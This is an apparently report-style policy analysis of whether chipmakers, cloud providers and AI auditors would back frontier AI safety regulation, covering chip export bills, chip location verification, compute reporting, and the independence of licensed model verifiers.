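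Publishers, studios and record companies have considerable money and access, and they have beaten AI companies in Congress. They are most useful to safety advocates when a proposal would override all state AI laws, as the proposed 2025 moratorium would have. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not override Tennessee's ELVIS Act or California's training data law, so it gave record companies and publishers little reason to fight for New York's right to regulate dangerous models.

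## Chipmakers and cloud providers

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, makes a profit selling them to AI developers. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit by renting out computers in their data centres to these developers. These suppliers earn more when developers build bigger models and win more users, so they have little reason to want a rule that slows developers down.

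Suppliers in earlier safety fights mostly sided with their customers. Reactor makers joined power companies in asking Congress to limit their liability, and the parts maker that had helped develop the airbag told regulators that carmakers could not meet the deadline.

### What suppliers have at stake

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November 2026, of which about $108 billion (93%) came from data centres. If a safety rule reduced those data-centre sales by 1%, Nvidia would lose about $4.3 billion of revenue a year and, at its recent profit margin of 56%, about $2.4 billion of profit. A $5 million campaign against the rule would pay for itself within a year if it cut the rule's chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points.

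A rule on frontier AI might not reduce Nvidia's sales. Testing models also takes chips, and while chips are scarce, other buyers will take any chips a developer gives up. But Nvidia can't be sure of this, and it loses nothing by opposing a rule that might hurt it.

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments in its securities filing of 2 November, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, so Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing quickly. Its suppliers have planned their own expansion around such promises, and they would suffer if a regulator held its models back for long.

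Many suppliers also own part of their customers. These are some of the deals the companies announced, and later funding rounds have changed the percentages:

| Supplier | Investment | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); up to $5 billion in Anthropic (November 2025) | $250 billion of cloud services for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion in Anthropic (November 2025); $30 billion in OpenAI (February 2026) | Nvidia chips, often through a cloud provider |
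| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024; up to $50 billion in OpenAI (February 2026) | Cloud services and Amazon's own chips |
| Google | A minority stake in Anthropic | Up to a million of Google's own AI chips |

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. If a new law had cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the stake would have lost $13.5 billion in value.

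### The GAIN AI Act

Chipmakers and their customers disagreed in 2025 over who should get scarce chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. In October 2025 the Senate added a version of it to the annual defence bill.

Anthropic publicly supported the act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had also endorsed it and that Amazon had privately told Senate staff it was in favour. All three buy large numbers of chips, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the act would restrict competition.

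Nvidia had better access to decision-makers. In early December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and then Republican senators behind closed doors (Fortune, 2025). Huang told reporters at the Capitol that the GAIN AI Act would damage the United States more than earlier chip export rules that the administration had scrapped, and that state-by-state regulation of AI would halt the industry. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill, and within days Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

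*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act. Huang did not confirm this. Two of the largest companies in the world and a leading AI developer supported the act, but it still failed, partly because the White House backed Nvidia.

### The Chip Security Act

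Eight House members from both parties introduced their version of the Chip Security Act, a bill to curb chip smuggling, on 15 May 2025. It would have required companies such as Nvidia to add location verification to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had already planned a bill giving the Commerce Department six months to write such a requirement, Reuters reported.

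Huang said at the time that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this, pointing to a market in Shenzhen where vendors openly sold Nvidia's H100, which the United States had barred from China. Nvidia argued that tracking would weaken its products, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill's text rules out reading it as a kill switch requirement. The fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk.

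In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features. Foreign buyers who suspect that Washington can track or disable their chips may buy from someone else, even if the suspicion is wrong.

### The 2026 defence bill and the Huang hearing

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export measures into the next defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. They do the following, according to Faisal:

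| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips of the Blackwell class, a generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips shipped abroad |
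| MATCH Act | Press allies to limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron |

Nvidia lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, as it had the year before. The politics changed in November, when reports appeared about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was an agent and never gave her confidential information. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), the department tightened its rules on 16 November, the first policy response to the scandal.

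Huang turned down an invitation to testify in June and offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. On 3 December he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he accepted that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to work with the government.

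The admission removed Nvidia's main argument against tracking, but the hearing probably did little to advance the bill. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, had agreed to them shortly before it started. The scandal had already given them momentum, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which included versions of all three measures. The House could vote within days, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

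Banks asked why Huang now supported the kind of legislation that Nvidia had spent so much to stop. One possible reason is that it would now cost Nvidia little revenue. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, and its $2.4 billion of sales to China last quarter, all of less advanced chips, were about 2% of its revenue. The Blackwell ban would mostly write an existing restriction into law. Huang's written statement commits Nvidia only to comply with whatever policy the government sets, and does not endorse any bill.

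### What chips and clouds could tell a regulator

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and chipmakers and cloud providers know who has them. Their records could help officials check what developers report, including safety plans that may be misleading, or find a developer that reports nothing. There are four main ways to do this, and chipmakers or cloud providers have already tried parts of two.

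**Location checks.** A computer at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The key shows which chip replied, and the delay shows how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2.

A chip that replies to a computer in one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can only appear farther away than it is. The smuggler could still disconnect the chip, and an inspector would then know that it was missing but not where it was. The smuggler could also extract the chip's key and answer from another machine.

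Nvidia has built its own version, called Fleet Intelligence. It uses data from the server as well as the delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, a check could tell a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but not always from one in the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

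*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the tool is free to customers, so Nvidia pays for the software. This is a modest cost for a company that earned $65 billion in a quarter. When Congress wanted to require tracking, Nvidia warned of spyware, but it later required tracking of some customers itself. Unlike a law, a voluntary scheme lets Nvidia decide which customers to include and when to start.

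**Reports of large training runs.** The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and a developer rents 20,000 of them. The training run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the order would cost about $83 million. A cloud provider would be very unlikely to overlook an order that large, and one employee could report it in very little time.

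A cloud provider's report would not show what the customer was doing. A company that rents 20,000 chips may be training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one, and most providers promise not to look. A developer could also split a training run between two providers so that neither saw enough to report, and Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. An official would need to combine the providers' reports and compare them with chipmakers' sales records.

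President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centres went further, and small cloud providers would have found such licences much harder to get than Microsoft would.

Banks must identify their customers, and cloud providers could do the same before renting out thousands of chips. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring this for foreign customers. The Biden administration proposed a rule three years later that would also have made cloud providers report foreigners who trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies objected to the paperwork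 and the loss of privacy, and the rule was still unfinished when Biden left office. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, and to be able to cut off their access. Its successor, SB 53, dropped these requirements.

Megaspeed shows why a check on chip buyers would have to cover their funding as well as their registration. Its ownership moved to a new Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened controls on companies with headquarters in China. Four days after the move, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire,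 2026). It would have passed a check of its registration alone, but asking where its money came from might have revealed that the Chinese company Alibaba had promised to be its main customer.

Asking such questions is cheap, since a $10,000 investigation would add about 0.01% to the $83 million order in the example above. Refusing the customer would have cost Nvidia billions of dollars of business. McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the case a warning against leaving export enforcement to private companies. The same warning applies to a safety rule that relies on cloud providers to report their best customers.

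In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector would repeat small parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched. This would make it hard for a developer to hide that it had trained a secret model or used ten times as much computation as it had declared. The method would give a regulator far more information than a location check, but it would also be the most expensive for chipmakers, which would have to redesign their chips, protect them against tampering and persuade customers that rivals could not read the records.

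No bill in Congress requires this. The Chip Security Act bars anyone from interpreting its terms to include a kill switch. That also limits what the act could do for frontier AI oversight, because an official who ordered a developer to stop using a model could not enforce the order through the chips. Lawmakers probably included the ban to win wider support, and it has a good security rationale, since a hacker who found such a switch could shut down hospitals and banks.

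### Chipmakers that compete with Nvidia

Salop and Scheffman's theory suggests that a smaller chipmaker might support a rule that cost Nvidia more than it cost the smaller company. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in AI chips, instead lobbied alongside Nvidia in 2026 to remove or weaken the export measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). AMD wants to sell to the same Chinese customers, and a ban on both companies would not help it catch up with Nvidia. AMD also depends on AI developers. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough.

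Google and Amazon are more plausible opponents of Nvidia, because they design their own AI chips and use most of them in their own data centres. Export limits cost them less than they cost Nvidia, and location checks would be easy for them because they own the buildings. But their interest is in weakening a rival supplier, and neither company would sell more chips if the law required safer models.

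The clearest commercial supporters of chip tracking are companies that sell it. In June 2026, a group of firms that track shipments of sensitive technology backed the Chip Security Act (Perlo 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

### Clouds that sell many companies' models

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell models from several developers to their business customers. A cloud provider with many models to sell has less to lose from an emergency order suspending one of them than that model's developer does. Suppose a model brings in $3 billion a year through one cloud, split equally between the provider and the developer, and an official suspends it for 45 days. The suspension would interrupt about $370 million of sales. If 70% of the customers moved to another model on the same cloud, the provider would lose about $55 million and the developer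 about $185 million.

A cloud provider that sold every developer's models and owned none of the developers might well support frontier AI oversight. Outside audits could help it decide which models to offer and reassure customers such as hospitals and banks. If courts began to hold cloud providers liable for the models they resell, it would want developers to bear that cost.

The three largest clouds reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. All three own stakes in AI developers, and Google also trains Gemini itself. The neoclouds usually rent out chips and do not resell models, and several rely on one or two developers for much of their revenue. A small, independent cloud would have the right incentives to support safety regulation but little money to lobby with.

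### A national lead and a safer model

Export controls restrict who may buy a product, while frontier AI oversight restricts how a developer builds and uses a model, wherever its customers are. A congressional ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would not make a dangerous American model safer. David Feith, a former Trump official, defended export controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) as a way to preserve America's technological, economic and national security advantages.

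Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants both kinds of rule but distinguishes between them. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) includes her opening statement, in which she called for limits on AI development but added that people who disagreed about regulation still agreed on keeping American AI from China's military. This is why chip bills attract Republicans who would vote against safety audits. Banks and Scott's support for chip bills is therefore almost no evidence that they would support safety rules.

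Supporters of export controls who worry about catastrophe argue that a longer lead over China gives American developers time for safety work. If Chinese developers are two years behind, American ones can test their models for an extra six months and still be ahead. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also racing one another, so they would only use the lead for safety work if a law required all of them to.

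Chip controls help more directly with the objection that American rules would let China take the market. A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent enough advanced chips is less able to overtake an American one that has to wait for an audit. But the controls could also push China to build up its own chip industry, which American inspectors could not inspect.

The strongest practical link is through the cloud. The Commerce rule of 16 November bars China from renting large quantities of chips that it may not buy, and requires licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The defence bill would make the department license remote access too. To keep Chinese customers out, cloud providers will need to know who is renting their chips, and how many. Congress could then let safety regulators use the information collected for export control, at little extra cost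 to the providers. Suppliers would have built part of an oversight system without lobbying for it.

### Suppliers and the five questions

A disaster that turned the public or governments against AI would hurt chipmakers and cloud providers, especially Nvidia, which has no other business of comparable size. But that loss is uncertain and in the future, while every large order adds to this year's profits. Suppliers can also limit their exposure easily. For example, a cloud provider can refuse a customer, change its terms or, if one developer fails, rent the same machines to another.

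Chipmakers and cloud providers face no obstacle to organising a campaign for AI safety regulation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google are each big enough to pay for any campaign alone, and they have as much money and political access as any industry in the country. But they aren't independent of AI developers, because they own shares in the developers, depend on their orders, or compete with them directly.

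Chipmakers and cloud providers might support some rules out of self-interest. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act because it would have helped them get chips, and large cloud providers could accept identity checks that smaller ones would struggle to afford. Nvidia is likely to resist any limit on open-weight models because every company that runs one needs chips, whether or not it buys anything from OpenAI or Anthropic. In written testimony, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, described these models as important to America's freedom to innovate.

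## Auditors, testers and security firms

A rule that requires a product or service creates an industry with a reason to defend the rule. Auditors would lose customers if Congress repealed a law requiring audits, while chipmakers can sell to AI developers with or without regulation. US pollution limits gave makers of catalytic converters a reason to defend those limits, and a 2002 accounting law did the same for the firms that audit large companies. Neither industry seems to have done much to help pass the law it benefited from.

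### Catalytic converters

The Clean Air Act of 1970 aimed to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons by 90%. In 1974 General Motors introduced the catalytic converter, which turns most of these gases into less harmful ones before they leave the exhaust, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. Catalyst manufacturers, rather than carmakers, led the development of later, more effective converters. These manufacturers depended on carmakers for sales, as the airbag's developer had, but this time carmakers had few other ways to meet the law.

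The converter makers formed their trade association, MECA, in 1976, six years after Congress passed the law. Individual companies may have lobbied earlier, but Live Science credits the Act, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency and California, which pushed carmakers hard in the early 1970s. The new association could not stop carmakers from persuading Congress in 1977 to delay the limits to 1980 and 1981 and relax the one on nitrogen oxides.

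MECA has since helped maintain and extend the rules. In 2007 it told California's air regulator that it had long worked with the agency on rules for replacement converters. MECA's *Supplying Clean Mobility for 50 years* says openly that the association works with policymakers to "grow the market" for its members' products. Such an ally is useful to a regulator because, when a carmaker says that a limit is impossible, a converter maker can produce a device that meets it, and anyone can measure the result at the exhaust pipe. Converters have cut emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides by up to 96%.

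### Accountants and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, with only three members voting against it, after accounting scandals destroyed the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. According to Romano, the accountants' professional body had opposed the bill, which put audit firms under a new regulator and stopped them from selling many other services to the companies they audited.

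The Act then made accountants a lot of money. Its Section 404 requires managers to report on the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check that report. A survey by the law firm Foley & Lardner found that average audit fees at public companies with revenue below $1 billion rose from $532,000 in the 2003 financial year to about $1 million in 2004 (LawFuel, *SOX's Section 404 Hits Hard*). The largest accounting firms received 97.3% of the audit fees that public companies paid (Schwartz and Evans, 2011). Some of the increase may therefore reflect market power, because the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had left companies with fewer firms to choose from.

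Small companies paid the most in audit fees relative to their size. Fox News reported Government Accountability Office figures showing that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, nearly nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth over $1 billion.

Audit firms had an interest in keeping the rule as it was. Buyouts' *Short-sighted Big Four choose profits over SOX reform*, an opinion piece in a magazine for investors, accused them of defending it at the expense of small companies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted that Section 404 is only 168 words long and blamed much of its cost on how regulators implemented it and auditors interpreted it. Congress eventually exempted many small and newly listed companies from the outside check, as GAO noted in 2025, but large companies still have to pay for it. The rule also had public benefits.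 According to GAO, regulators, companies and investors generally agreed in 2006 that the Act had improved confidence in the markets.

### Who would check AI models

The FRONTIER Act would create a similar market for licensed verifiers, which the bill calls "independent verification organizations". A verifier would see the developer's unredacted records and report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The second tier's yearly auditors would not need a licence.

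Several kinds of organisation could do this work:

- Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. AVERI works mainly on how such audits should be done.
- Consulting and accounting firms already have large corporate clients. The defence contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for customers.
- Specialist insurers test AI products before covering them.
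- Cybersecurity companies could protect models from theft, because the bill requires developers to explain how they secure their models' weights.

The evaluators are the most relevant to catastrophic risk, and they are small. There is no published total for the sector. AVERI reportedly set out to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, which is about $460,000 per person per year. If ten such organisations employed 40 people each at that cost, they would spend about $184 million a year:

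10 × 40 × $460,000 = $184 million.

This is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of two or three. For comparison, AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races alone in the 2026 elections.

The FRONTIER Act could increase the sector's income considerably. Suppose seven developers fell into the top tier and each paid $50 million a year for verification. Verifiers would take in $350 million a year and, at a 10% profit margin, earn $350 million in profit over ten years. A $5 million campaign that raised the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points would then be worth $17.5 million to the sector. To break even on funding the campaign alone, a verifier would have to expect about 29% of the market, which no company can count on before the government has issued any licences.

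The market is too small to matter much to the large firms. The four biggest accounting firms together have more than $200 billion in worldwide revenue, and the whole market would add less than 0.2% to that.

### What they have asked for

Donors have therefore paid for most of the campaigning. Fathom, the most active group, says it takes no money from corporations. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Fathom turned a version of this idea into model legislation. It began lobbying before the industry it wanted existed, whereas the converter makers organised only after they had a market to protect.

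Fathom sponsored California's SB 813 in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the bill's private certifiers. The committee listed 21 individuals in support, and the opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce and lawyers who represent injured consumers. An early version of the bill offered protection from lawsuits to developers that met a certifier's standards. This would have made certificates more valuable to developers, but could have left victims without compensation. A certifier's commercial interest can therefore conflict with liability, which also gives developers a reason to be careful.

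Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, together with a bill that creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how verifiers can check AI systems against state law. Connecticut has also created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

Fathom praised the federal FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, instead of waiting until a catastrophe was imminent. This would strengthen oversight and make a verifier's recommendations harder to ignore. Freedman (Fathom's chief executive) and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticised OpenAI's proposal because it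 would let developers hire their own auditors without government licensing.

Cybersecurity companies are much richer than the evaluators. Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest, had revenue of $9.2 billion in its 2025 financial year. But no cybersecurity company was among the FRONTIER Act's published endorsers, and their interest in safer models is mixed, because a model that helps criminals break into businesses gives those businesses a reason to buy more protection. Security companies are more likely to support rules that make AI developers guard their weights than rules that limit what a model can do.

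### What could go wrong

A required audit can become a formality. New York's RAISE Act makes developers describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that a developer could satisfy it with rigorous evaluators or careless consultants. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit has a related weakness, because a company that promises to run three easy tests passes if it runs all three.

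Audits are also much harder to judge than converters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that experts still struggle to design tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Axios that many evaluations measure only performance and miss problems such as how often a model creates security flaws in software. An auditing industry could therefore defend a rule for decades without anyone knowing whether the rule had made AI safer.

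A second problem is that the developer pays the verifier's fees. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a developer might also avoid a strict one. It favors compulsory insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also stands to lose money.

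A client can compromise an auditor's judgment while providing only a small share of its revenue. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000 for auditing and other services, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved Enron's misleading accounts. An AI verifier with two clients that paid it equal amounts would lose half its income if one left.

Verifiers could also lobby for unnecessary complexity, as critics accused accountants of doing. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to report at least every six months and lets them decide whether to report more often, so a verifier that charged by the report could earn more by writing more. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy. That rewards careful work, but it gives verifiers a reason to list every weakness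 they can think of, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

The bill would make lawsuits against verifiers very difficult. People could sue over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But under the bill, a careless verifier would risk little except losing its licence.

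### Keeping verifiers independent

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for yearly auditors in the FRONTIER Act | Auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and pay may not depend on the result | The developer still chooses the auditor and can change it |
| Licences for verifiers in the FRONTIER Act | Applicants must show independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding | The Commerce Department has yet to define independence |
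| Yearly GAO report in the FRONTIER Act | GAO tells Congress how independent and competitive the verifiers are | GAO can recommend changes but not order them |
| California's register of auditors | Auditors enrol with the state, and people can report misconduct | It may discover bad audits only after the fact |
| Government assignment, proposed by Trahan | Officials choose the evaluator, so the developer cannot shop around | Officials may have their own reasons to want a lenient one |

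The definition of independence will matter a great deal to existing evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the leading companies. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. But one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI incident in July is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. The AI research community is small, and former employees of developers often know best how to test a model. Regulators could therefore exclude the most competent people if they define independence strictly, or license a developer's friends if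 they define it loosely.

Trahan's proposal addresses the fee problem more directly. Developers could pay the same $50 million a year into a common fund, from which the government would pay whichever evaluator it had assigned. An evaluator would not lose a client by failing a model, but it would depend on the government, whose interests can also conflict with safety. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to the White House. An administration that wanted a model released quickly could assign an evaluator it expected to approve the model.

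The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit evaluators and fund their work, so that they depend on neither developers nor officials. This looks better than letting either group choose the evaluators, as long as the body has a guaranteed income that neither can cut.

### Auditors and the five questions

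| Question | Specialist evaluators | Consulting and accounting firms | Security companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they lose from unsafe AI or gain from a rule? | They gain from a rule, though many of their staff also want to prevent catastrophes | They gain from a rule | They can gain from a rule and from the danger |
| Have they a cheaper way out than lobbying? | No, because developers can withdraw voluntary access | Yes, they have other services to sell | Yes, they can sell protection to everyone else |
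| Are they concentrated or organised? | They are few but small | Yes, with strong professional bodies | Partly, with several large companies |
| Would the rule they want reduce catastrophic risk? | Yes, if the tests are rigorous | Less, if they mainly check paperwork | Partly, by making models harder to steal |
| Have they money, access and independence? | Little money, and they need developers' cooperation | Money and access, but developers may be clients | Money and access, but many use developers' models |

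Of the three groups, specialist evaluators want the rules closest to frontier AI oversight, but they are the weakest lobbyists. An early law could make them stronger, but lawmakers have hesitated to pass one partly because the evaluators are weak. In July 2025 a version of California's SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it, time to grow. The final law did not require the audits.

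Illinois may break this circle, because its 2026 law requires outside audits, as IAPP notes. Massachusetts could go further. In July its Senate approved a requirement to hire independent evaluators, but the provision is part of a larger economic bill, and the House version does not contain it. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the provision will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027. If these states' rules give even a few firms a steady income from testing, those firms will have a reason to oppose any federal bill, such as Anthropic's leaked draft, that would replace the rules with weaker ones.
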